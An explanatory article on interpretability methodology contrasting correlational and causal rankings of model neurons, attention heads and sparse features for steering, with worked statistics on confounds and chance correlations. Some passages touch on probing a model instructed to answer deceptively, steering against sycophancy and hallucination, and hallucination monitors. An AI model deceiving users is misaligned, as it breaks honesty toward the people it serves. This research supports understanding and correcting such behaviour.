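# Choosing model components for intervention: correlational and causal rankings

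## What is being selected, and how do the two kinds of ranking differ?

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record these numbers while it runs, and can also overwrite them. Overwriting them can change what the model does without retraining it, for example by making a chatbot less willing to go along with a false claim. But a language model has hundreds of thousands of internal components, so whoever makes the edit must first decide which ones to change. In practice, they score every component, rank the components by score, and edit the ones at the top.

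Researchers rank components using two kinds of score. A correlational ranking orders components by how closely their activity varies with the behaviour while the model runs undisturbed. A causal ranking orders them by how much the behaviour changes when researchers alter each one. Researchers commonly choose components by correlation and then edit them anyway. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe this mismatch in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, writing that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional".

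### Neurons, attention heads and sparse features

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token, the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to that vector the outputs of its attention heads and the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h \text{head}_{l,h} + \text{mlp}_l$$

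Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or change one without affecting the others in the same layer. Here, a "unit" is any part that a researcher can select and alter this way.

A neuron is one coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines it more exactly as one coordinate of the input to the down-projection, the matrix that maps the hidden layer back to the residual stream. A neuron's activity is a single number per token. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) had 348,160 neurons to choose from in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons each. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six models for neurons whose activity runs high while the model is making something up.

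An attention head moves information between tokens. It takes a weighted average of vectors computed at the current and earlier tokens and adds a projection of the result to the current one. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, give a model a short record with a website's domain name and IP address, then ask for the address. Something has to carry the address from the record to the place where the answer begins, and in a transformer only attention heads can do that. Heads are far fewer than neurons: the five models in this study have between 128 and 1,152. (Confusingly, Kadir and colleagues also use "neuron" for a single dimension of a head's output.)

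Sparse features are not part of the original model. On the usual account a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to pull these apart. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a long list of mostly zero numbers $a$, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$a = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = aW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

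Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a common training objective, which is to minimise $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$. The first term favours accurate reconstruction of the vector, and the second favours keeping few entries active. Each entry of $a$ is one sparse feature, and its row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes to the residual stream. For example, one feature might be active when a model declines a dangerous request. The dictionaries are large. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) worked with about 16,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, more than 400,000 in total.

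### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation replaces a unit's activity with a value that carries no information about the current prompt. The replacement may be zero, the unit's average over many prompts, or its value on some other prompt. Kadir and colleagues set one head's output to zero at every token and measure how much the probability of the correct IP address falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations.

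Patching is more targeted than ablation because the replacement comes from a prompt chosen to differ in one respect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one unit with its saved value, and checks whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so a shift singles out units involved in distinguishing the landmarks. Ablating the same unit might break the answer for other reasons, such as damage to the grammar.

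Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. In its simplest form

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To steer with a sparse feature, one adds a multiple of its decoder direction. For a single neuron, Gao and colleagues multiply the activity by a factor between 0 and 3, which amounts to adding or subtracting a multiple of what was already there. A factor of 0 is the same thing as zero ablation, so the boundary between these techniques is less sharp than the names suggest.

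### From a list of scores to an edit

Researchers usually start with contrasting prompts, either some that produce the behaviour and some that do not, or matched pairs, such as prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum. They score every unit on these prompts, keep the $k$ highest-ranked units (the top-k set), alter them all together, and measure the effect on prompts not used in the selection.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, applies the whole sequence with a causal score. The first stage patches each of 1,152 attention heads singly on a set of discovery pairs. The second patches the top heads jointly on separate validation pairs, for set sizes $k$ of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. The chosen set is then tested once on held-out pairs. If the same prompts were used to pick the heads, choose $k$ and measure the reported effect, luck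 would inflate the result at each step.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early method for making Meta's LLaMA models more truthful, takes a similar approach using a correlational score. It trains a small classifier on each head's output and steers the heads whose classifiers best distinguish truthful from untruthful statements.

With either kind of ranking, the result needs a control. Altering a hundred units of any kind may change a model's answers, so *How VLMs Plan What's Next* repeats every patch on a random set of heads of the same size. Cavus and colleagues also match the layers, drawing as many random neurons from each layer as were selected there. This layer-matched random control matters because edits at some depths can disturb the output much more than edits at others. A random set spread evenly over the network could have a weaker or stronger effect than the selected set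 for that reason alone.

What counts as a good intervention has two parts. One is efficacy, the size of the change in the target behaviour. The other is side effects, meaning changes in anything else, and these are common. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and found significant shifts in between a third and a half of the behaviour pairs they tested. To put numbers on such damage, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, take the unsteered model's score on some other measure and subtract the steered model's:

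$$\Delta M(\alpha) = M_{\text{unsteered}} - M_{\text{steered}}(\alpha)$$

A positive value means that steering made things worse. Their measures include fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). They also report a combined score, the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2: how clearly a response expresses the target concept, how relevant it is to the request, and how fluent it is. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero, so a response that keeps mentioning the target concept but is rated zero for fluency scores zero overall.

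Cho and colleagues use a simpler measure for question answering, the side effect ratio, which is the fraction of changed answers that steering made worse. The ratio needs to be reported with the number of changed answers, since 0.2 could mean that two answers got worse or two hundred.

### The correlational scores

Let $z_i$ be the activity of unit $i$ on one prompt, and let $y$ be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. When a model generates many tokens, researchers first have to reduce the unit's activity to one number. Cho and colleagues generally take the maximum over those tokens. Five scores cover most of the literature.

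**Pearson correlation** measures how well a straight line relates activity to the label, on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$r_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_i)\operatorname{Var}(y)}}$$

**The difference of class means** is the average activity when the behaviour occurs minus the average when it does not:

$$d_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[z_i \mid y=0]$$

For a single number and a yes-or-no label, the difference of means $d_i$ and the correlation $r_i$ are closely related. If the behaviour occurs on a fraction $p$ of prompts and the unit's standard deviation is $s_i$, then $r_i = d_i\sqrt{p(1-p)}/s_i$. Since $p$ is the same for every unit, the two scores can order units differently only because some units vary more than others. For example, if half the answers are correct, a feature that averages 3 on correct answers and 1 on incorrect ones, with a standard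 deviation of 2, has a difference of means of 2 and a correlation of 0.5. For an attention head, whose output is a vector, the difference of means is also a vector and is often used as the steering direction.

**Probe accuracy** suits heads better as a ranking. A probe is a small classifier, typically a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to read the label from activations:

$$\hat{p}(y=1 \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

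With one probe per head, the head's score is the share of held-out prompts that its probe classifies correctly. If the prompts are split evenly between two classes, guessing gets half of them right.

**The probe coefficient** is a unit's weight in a single probe that takes all the units as inputs. Gao and colleagues feed in each neuron's share of its layer's output and fit the weights with a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, which makes most of them exactly zero. They keep the neurons with positive weights, whose activity counts as evidence of hallucination. Unlike the other scores, a coefficient depends on which other units are in the probe. If two neurons' activities rise and fall together, the fit may keep one neuron and drop the other, even though both correlate equally well with the label.

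**Information gain** measures how much uncertainty about the label disappears once an observer knows roughly how active the unit is. Kadir and colleagues sort each unit's activity into eight bins holding equal numbers of examples and compute

$$IG_i = H(Y) - \sum_b P(B_i=b)\,H(Y \mid B_i=b)$$

where $B_i$ is the bin and $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. With evenly split labels, a unit whose bin settles the label scores 1, and a unit with the same mix of labels in every bin scores 0. This score also catches patterns that a straight line misses, such as a unit whose activity is extreme in either direction when the behaviour occurs.

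### The causal score

The basic causal score is the behaviour with the unit altered minus the behaviour with it intact, averaged over prompts $x$:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[F(x;\ \text{unit } i \text{ altered}) - F(x;\ \text{intact})\big]$$

$F$ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer, or the gap in logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens) between the right answer and a particular wrong one. If ablating a head cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the log-probability falls from about −0.1 to −2.3, and the head's score is −2.2. A unit with a score of zero has no effect, at least for that alteration, behaviour and set of prompts.

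Conventions vary, which can make papers hard to compare. Kadir and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so the heads a model depends on get large positive scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) zeroes each head in turn on 300 fact-checking examples, takes the absolute change in the model's uncertainty, and keeps the top 100 heads. Absolute values can identify heads that matter, but they rank heads whose removal raises uncertainty alongside those whose removal lowers it, so an edit meant to push in one direction also needs the sign.

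### Two different questions

A correlational score measures how much an observer could learn about the behaviour from a unit's activity, while a causal score measures how the model's behaviour changes when the unit is altered. None of the five correlational formulas includes the model's output after an alteration. The labels may come from the model's own answers, but the model gave those answers with no unit altered. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) points out that one can compute a difference of means for every attention head, whether or not the head affects what the model writes. *CRANE* (2026), a study of multilingual models, similarly warns that a neuron can be selective for one language even if removing it doesn't harm the model's command of that language.

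For some purposes, a correlational ranking is the right one. A monitor that flags likely hallucinations needs units that track hallucination, even if those units have no effect on the model's output. But an edit meant to change the model's behavior has to target units that affect that behavior.

Correlational scores are nonetheless popular for editing, mainly because they take little compute. With 300 prompts, 300 forward passes (single runs of the model) record the activity of all 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and every correlational score can be computed from those recordings. Altering the neurons one at a time on the same prompts would take about 104 million more passes, though some approximations need less compute. Cho and colleagues keep only running totals for each feature, so they do not need to store the activations.

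Ranking components by correlation alone can be a mistake when the edit is meant to make a model safer or more truthful. Gao and colleagues' targets include accepting false premises, abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and complying with harmful requests. If a developer suppresses neurons that predict these faults very well but don't cause them, the model remains as prone to the faults as before, yet the developer may conclude that the problem is under control. Steering a wrongly chosen unit may also push the behaviour the wrong way or damage something unrelated.

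*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks heads by probe accuracy, takes the top 48 for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken view), and then keeps only those whose removal reduces the unwanted behaviour. Without this second step, a head that only registers a user's pressure could be selected instead of one that causes sycophancy.

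## Why can a unit track a behaviour without contributing to it?

The head that only registers a user's pressure is one example of a wider problem. A correlational score reflects any link between a unit and a behaviour, not just the unit's effect on that behaviour. The other links come from the structure of transformers and from how researchers construct their prompts. Unlike chance correlations, they would remain in an infinitely large dataset.

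### Copies that nothing reads

Suppose a signal $c$ drives the behaviour and also drives a second unit $u$, and no later part of the model uses $u$:

$$u \longleftarrow c \longrightarrow \text{behaviour}$$

Recording $u$ is then nearly as informative as recording $c$, but changing $u$ has no effect. Transformers can hold many such copies. An MLP's hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so the down-projection must map a subspace with at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions to zero. Activity in that subspace can vary with the prompt without affecting the MLP's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such directions "causally disconnected". A single neuron is rarely completely disconnected, since all its output weights would have to be zero, but later layers may respond to its output too weakly to matter. Ahmad, Bereux and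 colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, sort the neurons of image classifiers by cutting each one's outgoing connections and testing whether the score for a class changes. They call a neuron "neutral" if it carries varying information that does not influence that class label.

To see what a copy does to a ranking, take three units $c$, $u$ and $w$, each with variance 1, and let

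$$y = 2c + 0.5w + \varepsilon, \qquad u = 0.95c + \eta$$

Here $y$ is the behaviour, $c$ and $w$ are independent, $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance 0.75, and $\eta$ is independent noise that brings the variance of $u$ up to 1. The variance of $y$ is $4 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 5$, so the correlation between $u$ and $y$ is $0.95 \times 2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.85$.

| Unit | Correlation with $y$ | Effect on $y$ of adding 1 to the unit |
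|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0.89 | 2 |
| $u$ | 0.85 | 0 |
| $w$ | 0.22 | 0.5 |

A researcher who picks the top two units by correlation gets $c$ and $u$. Adding 1 to both raises $y$ by 2, all because of $c$. If the researcher ranks by causal effect instead, the top two are $c$ and $w$, and adding 1 to both raises $y$ by 2.5.

Collecting more data does not correct the ranking. The sampling error of a correlation is roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, which at 100 prompts is about 0.03 for $u$ and 0.10 for $w$. The two correlations differ by 0.63, so the wrong order is already almost certain at 100 prompts and would be even more likely at 10,000.

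Fitting all three units in one regression helps in this case. With enough data, the coefficients are 2 for $c$, 0 for $u$ and 0.5 for $w$. But this works only because $c$ is among the inputs. If the researcher recorded only neurons and $c$ is an attention head, the regression gives $u$ a coefficient of 1.9 and $w$ 0.5, even though $u$ still has no effect on the behaviour. In general, recordings of activity do not determine what altering a unit will do.

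### Common causes in the prompts

The topic, length or wording of a prompt can drive a unit and the behaviour separately:

$$\text{unit} \longleftarrow \text{topic, length or wording} \longrightarrow \text{behaviour}$$

If a model makes things up more often on questions about minor football clubs, a feature that activates on football will correlate with hallucination, but suppressing that feature won't make the model more accurate.

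Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B's activations for questions from three benchmarks, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probes identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, so a probe could succeed by recognising the benchmark's format and vocabulary. After the researchers removed the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the response length from the activations, accuracy fell to chance.

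That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because benchmark and reasoning type coincide perfectly in this dataset. Removing one also removes the other, so accuracy would have fallen even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The steering test is more informative. Sahoo and colleagues compared steering along the direction between two class averages with steering along 20 random directions at the same strength. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well (p = 0.286).

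Wording also confounded a ranking by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They ranked sparse features by the standardised difference in mean activation between reasoning and non-reasoning text and kept the top 100. Then they took a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features.

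Ma and colleagues also give a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. In their idealised model, reasoning text contributes a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction. The rest of the reasoning is spread over many directions, because the same argument can take many forms. The sparsity penalty shrinks each entry by $\lambda/2$ and zeroes any entry smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a cue of size 1 shrinks to 0.8. Variation of the same overall size, spread over 100 directions, typically has size 0.1 in each, so nearly all of it falls below the threshold of 0.2 and is zeroed.

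Amplifying a feature that responds to "wait" may well make the model write "wait" more often, but it doesn't give control over the model's reasoning. In a small steering study, Ma and colleagues found minimal changes in benchmark results.

### Records of a decision already made

A transformer computes in a fixed order, layer by layer and token by token. Once some step has settled the answer, later units can reflect the answer without having had any part in it:

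$$\text{unit} \longleftarrow \text{decision} \longrightarrow \text{behaviour}$$

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied this in two-layer models trained on strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, yet removing the directions that encode depth did not lower accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

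Sharma and colleagues located the decision by patching in correct activations, which restored the behaviour fully when inserted after the second layer's attention step but not at all when inserted before it. Further interventions suggest that the attention step does use depth information to find the opener, so what the probe picks up may partly be left over from a computation that has already finished.

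Signals can stay readable over many layers because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. In Chameleon-7B, an image-and-text model, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a direction that a probe could use throughout layers 0 to 15. Intervening along that direction had the largest effect at layer 5.

Token position can also prevent a unit from contributing to a behaviour it tracks. No attention step follows the MLP in a transformer's last layer, so a neuron there can affect only the prediction made at its own token. On a 200-token prompt, its activity at the first 199 tokens cannot affect the first word of the answer, however well it correlates with that word. In earlier layers, a neuron's activity at one token can affect predictions at later tokens only if an attention head in a later layer attends to that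 token.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It identifies a circuit of 26 heads that account for most of this behaviour. These heads matter only at particular tokens, so the circuit contains 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. A score that takes the average or maximum of a head's activity over the whole prompt may therefore mostly reflect activity that doesn't affect the answer.

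Timing also mattered in a much larger model. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in 50 scenarios where it could either use tools such as web search or ask the user for help. Adding an "autonomy" vector at every token raised the average number of tool calls per scenario, not counting questions to the user, from 0.30 to 2.10. Adding it at the same strength only while the model was generating text gave 0.32. The choice between acting and asking seems to have been fixed before generation began, so a unit that tracked autonomy during generation could have ranked highly without offering any control over it. Most of this model's layers are recurrent, meaning that they carry a running summary from token to token, so an ordinary transformer may behave differently.

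### Units that oppose the behaviour

Some units are active because the behaviour is under way, and reduce it:

$$\text{signal} \xrightarrow{\;+\;} \text{behaviour}, \qquad \text{signal} \xrightarrow{\;+\;} \text{unit} \xrightarrow{\;-\;} \text{behaviour}$$

The best-understood example is attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because that word has already appeared. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism. Because the head responds when the model is about to repeat a word, a correlational ranking for repetition could easily place it near the top, even though suppressing it would increase repetition.

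A whole direction, like a single unit, can track a behaviour without contributing to it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a small language model at a stage of training when it picks the wrong one of two names more often than chance. One direction in the residual stream encodes whether a name has appeared before and was a plausible cause of these errors, but removing it lowered accuracy further, from 0.317 to 0.290. Subtracting four times as much lowered it to 0.230.

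Opposing units are not inert, so a causal score that ignores the sign of the change will not catch the mistake.

### Causes that barely correlate

Conversely, a unit can have a large effect but a low correlation, for example because its activity hardly varies across the prompts. Suppose the earlier example also had a unit with a coefficient of 2, the same as $c$, but a standard deviation of only 0.05. Its correlation with $y$ would be about 0.04.

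Wang and colleagues suggest that later parts of a network may rely on a unit's average activity as a constant offset. Such a unit would matter on every prompt, even though its activity would not be informative about any of them. Replacing its activity with the average would not reveal its importance, because the replacement preserves the offset the network depends on. Adding 1 to this unit's activity poses a practical problem, because it shifts the activity by 20 standard deviations, far outside the range the rest of the network has received.

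A unit can also affect a behaviour strongly but correlate with it only weakly, because another unit offsets its effect. Let $y = 2p - 2q + \varepsilon$, where $p$ and $q$ each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the independent noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 3.2. Adding 1 to $p$ raises $y$ by 2, but the correlation between $p$ and $y$ is only 0.1, because $q$ usually rises with $p$. Heads that copy a word and heads like L10H7 that suppress the copy form this kind of pair, although the cancellation is only partial.

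### A classifier's weights and the pattern of activity

The probe coefficient, which Gao and colleagues used to find hallucination neurons, can mislead in a way that the single-unit scores do not. A classifier may give a large weight to a unit that contains none of the signal, because that unit helps cancel noise in another. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their simplest example, one channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives both channels weights of equal size, though only the first contains the signal.

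The imbalance can be worse. In another of their examples, the average of channel $x_1$ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of $x_2$ is 0 in both. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The optimal linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so $x_2$ gets twice the weight of $x_1$ even though it carries no information about the class on its own.

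Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single extracted signal $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the example, the entry for $x_2$ is proportional to $-0.30 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 = 0$, as it should be. If the filter comes from ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the label. For a yes-or-no label that is the difference of class means again, up to a constant.

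The pattern corrects only one of the two errors, because it removes units that do not contain the signal but keeps units that contain it and have no effect. In the three-unit example, its entries for $c$, $u$ and $w$ are in the ratio 2 : 1.9 : 0.5, so the inert copy still ranks second. Haufe and colleagues write that interpretable methods could in extreme cases help a surgeon decide where it is safe to cut. A pattern alone can't support that decision, since a region that only receives a copy of the signal would also appear in it.

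In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 9B judge statements as true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively, and broke an existing truth probe down into sparse features. They ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and once by how strongly the gap between the model's "True" and "False" logits responded to a small change in each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features.

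Ablating features that ranked high in both the correlational and causal rankings flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number of features. Ablating features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%, even though the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as the shared ones did. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features, so the probe-only features had a weak effect rather than none. Alignment with a probe also doesn't measure how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 features chosen using the probe flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned with it.

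### Readable information that goes unused

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* and tested it on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no new probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well the model predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

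A probe could read coarse part-of-speech labels (noun, verb and so on) with 92.3% accuracy, and removing them cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Probes could also tell whether a word began or ended a phrase, with 85.1% and 83.1% accuracy respectively, where guessing the most common label would get about 59%. But removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94.2% and 94.3%, marginally above the original 94.0%. Across all six properties, probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to the damage done by removal, though six is a small number from which to estimate a correlation.

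The phrase-boundary result is less clear when BERT has to fill in a hidden word, which is closer to how it was trained. In that setting, removing the two kinds of boundary lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues also intervened at the end of the network, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the boundaries.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the removal method can strip out hundreds of directions, and much unrelated information with them. When they repeated the experiment for two detailed grammatical properties, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then used a method that removes only one direction per class. Removing fine-grained parts of speech this way cut word prediction accuracy to 65.4%, while random removal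 left it at 93.9%, so BERT does use this information. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but the original method tends to remove too much, so it is unlikely to have missed a large effect there.

Removing a unit may leave the behaviour unchanged even if the model uses the information that unit carries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that redundant copies or alternative pathways may preserve the behaviour when one copy is gone.

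Two probes in Yap's experiments were unusually closely matched. Each predicted a trait from the features of the same sparse autoencoder at layer 21, and Yap turned each probe into a steering vector by multiplying every feature's decoder direction by the probe's weight for that feature and adding the results. On held-out prompts, the probe for "risk calibration", roughly the willingness to take bold approaches, explained 79.5% of the variance in the labels ($R^2 = 0.795$), and the probe for eagerness to use tools explained 79.2%. The two steering vectors were similar in length and almost perpendicular.

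Steering with the tool-use vector raised the number of tool calls, excluding questions to the user, from 0.30 to 4.00 per scenario. The standardised effect was a modest 0.39 because the number of calls varied widely between scenarios. The risk-calibration vector produced no significant increase at any strength. Yap calls it "causally inert", which goes too far, since it did make the model ask for help less often. With this vector, the model made no tool calls at all, not even a question to the user, in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% without steering, so the vector suppressed the model's activity without producing bolder action.

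No one could have predicted this difference from the two fits. The labels recorded whether each prompt was written to bring out or suppress a trait, not what the model did in response, so either probe could have reached its $R^2$ by picking up the prompts' wording.

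## Why do chance correlations enter the ranking, and does more data remove them?

Inert copies and confounded prompts would mislead a correlational ranking even with unlimited data. Chance also distorts a ranking made from a few hundred prompts. A strong correlation that is very unlikely to arise by chance in any one unit is almost certain to arise somewhere among hundreds of thousands, and choosing the highest-scoring units selects for those whose scores chance has raised the most.

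### How high a lucky correlation can get

Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels at random across $n$ prompts, which breaks any real connection between units and labels. A unit's correlation with the shuffled labels then averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With 100 prompts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of 0.10. If an unrelated unit's activity follows a bell curve, the probability of a correlation beyond 0.4 in either direction is about 1 in 27,000, so a pool of 450,000 unrelated units would contain about 17 with correlations that large.

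Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, work out how high the luckiest unit gets. If $p$ units are independent of each other and of the label, their largest correlation $R$ approximately satisfies

$$nR^2 \approx 2\ln p - \ln(\ln p)$$

With 458,702 units and 100 prompts, the formula gives 0.48. This is slightly high because there are so few prompts; an exact calculation for bell-shaped activity puts the typical maximum at 0.46. The size of the pool matters much less than the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, a pool of only 1,152 units, as many as the attention heads in some of the models above, still has a typical maximum of 0.34. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 lowers the typical maximum for the large pool from 0.46 to 0.15.

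Chance inflates other correlational scores too. If 1,152 heads carry no information about the label and each head's probe is guessing, the best probe will typically classify about 66 of 100 held-out prompts correctly. A probe that combines several units can fit chance correlations even more closely. By the same approximation, a probe combining the ten neurons in the large pool with the strongest chance correlations would reach a correlation above 0.4 with the label at 1,000 prompts, measured on the prompts used to fit it.

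### A worked example

Suppose a model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, 458,752 in all, and a researcher measures each neuron's correlation with a behaviour over 100 prompts. Fifty neurons cause the behaviour and have a true correlation of 0.35 with it, and the other 458,702 are independent of it. The researcher keeps every neuron whose measured correlation exceeds a cut-off in absolute value.

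| Cut-off | Causal neurons kept | Others kept by chance | Causal share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | 0.05 on average | 97% |
| 0.4 | about 14 | about 17 | 46% |
| 0.3 | about 36 | about 1,100 | 3% |

The share of causal neurons falls sharply as the list gets longer, because irrelevant neurons far outnumber causal ones just below any cut-off. A researcher who knew that there were 50 causal neurons and took the top 50 would find about 17 of them. Keeping only positive correlations would halve the number of irrelevant neurons that pass each cut-off by chance, but more than 500 would remain at the lowest cut-off.

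The selected neurons' scores are also inflated. Neurons scoring above 0.4 have an average measured correlation of about 0.44, but their true correlations average about 0.16, because the true correlation is 0.35 for the causal neurons and zero for the others.

With 1,000 prompts, the cut-off of 0.3 keeps about 48 of the 50 causal neurons and practically none of the others, so more data does remove chance correlations. More data is needed when the causal neurons correlate more weakly. By the formula above, a typical causal neuron in this pool with true correlation $\rho$ scores higher than every irrelevant one once $n$ exceeds about $23.5/\rho^2$. That is roughly 190 prompts for a correlation of 0.35 and 2,350 for a correlation of 0.1.

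These numbers come from a simplified example. Real causal units vary in how strongly they correlate with the behaviour, and real pools also contain inert units that are not independent of it. Real neurons also correlate with one another, which doesn't change the expected counts but makes the actual counts vary more between sets of prompts. One set might yield hardly any lucky neurons and another a hundred.

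The shape of a unit's activity matters more, especially for sparse features. Suppose the behaviour occurs on 5 of 100 prompts and a feature is active on only one of the 100. There is a 1 in 20 chance that this prompt is one of the five, which would give the feature a correlation of 0.44. For bell-shaped activity, the probability of a correlation that high is about 1 in 200,000. A dictionary with thousands of rarely active features could therefore contain far more features with high correlations by chance than the table indicates.

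The calculation also assumes that the 100 prompts are independent. Ten answers to the same question, or fifty tokens from the same answer, are not ten or fifty independent observations. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings that change slowly over time. *INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) simulated 500 neural signals and 20 behavioural variables, with real links between 5% of the pairs. With standard tests that treat successive moments as independent, only 6–13% of the detected links were real. Most of the false detections disappeared when each correlation was instead compared with those obtained after shifting one recording in time relative to the other. The shift preserves the slow changes in both recordings but breaks the link between them. The equivalent for a language model would be to shuffle labels by question, keeping all answers to a question together.

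### Two meanings of "noisy"

A selected unit can be called noisy because its correlation will vanish in fresh data, like those of the 17 lucky neurons above. It can also be called noisy because altering it does nothing, even though its correlation is perfectly reproducible, as with the inert copy $u$ in the earlier three-unit example. Testing on fresh prompts detects only the first problem, since an inert copy's correlation persists in new data.

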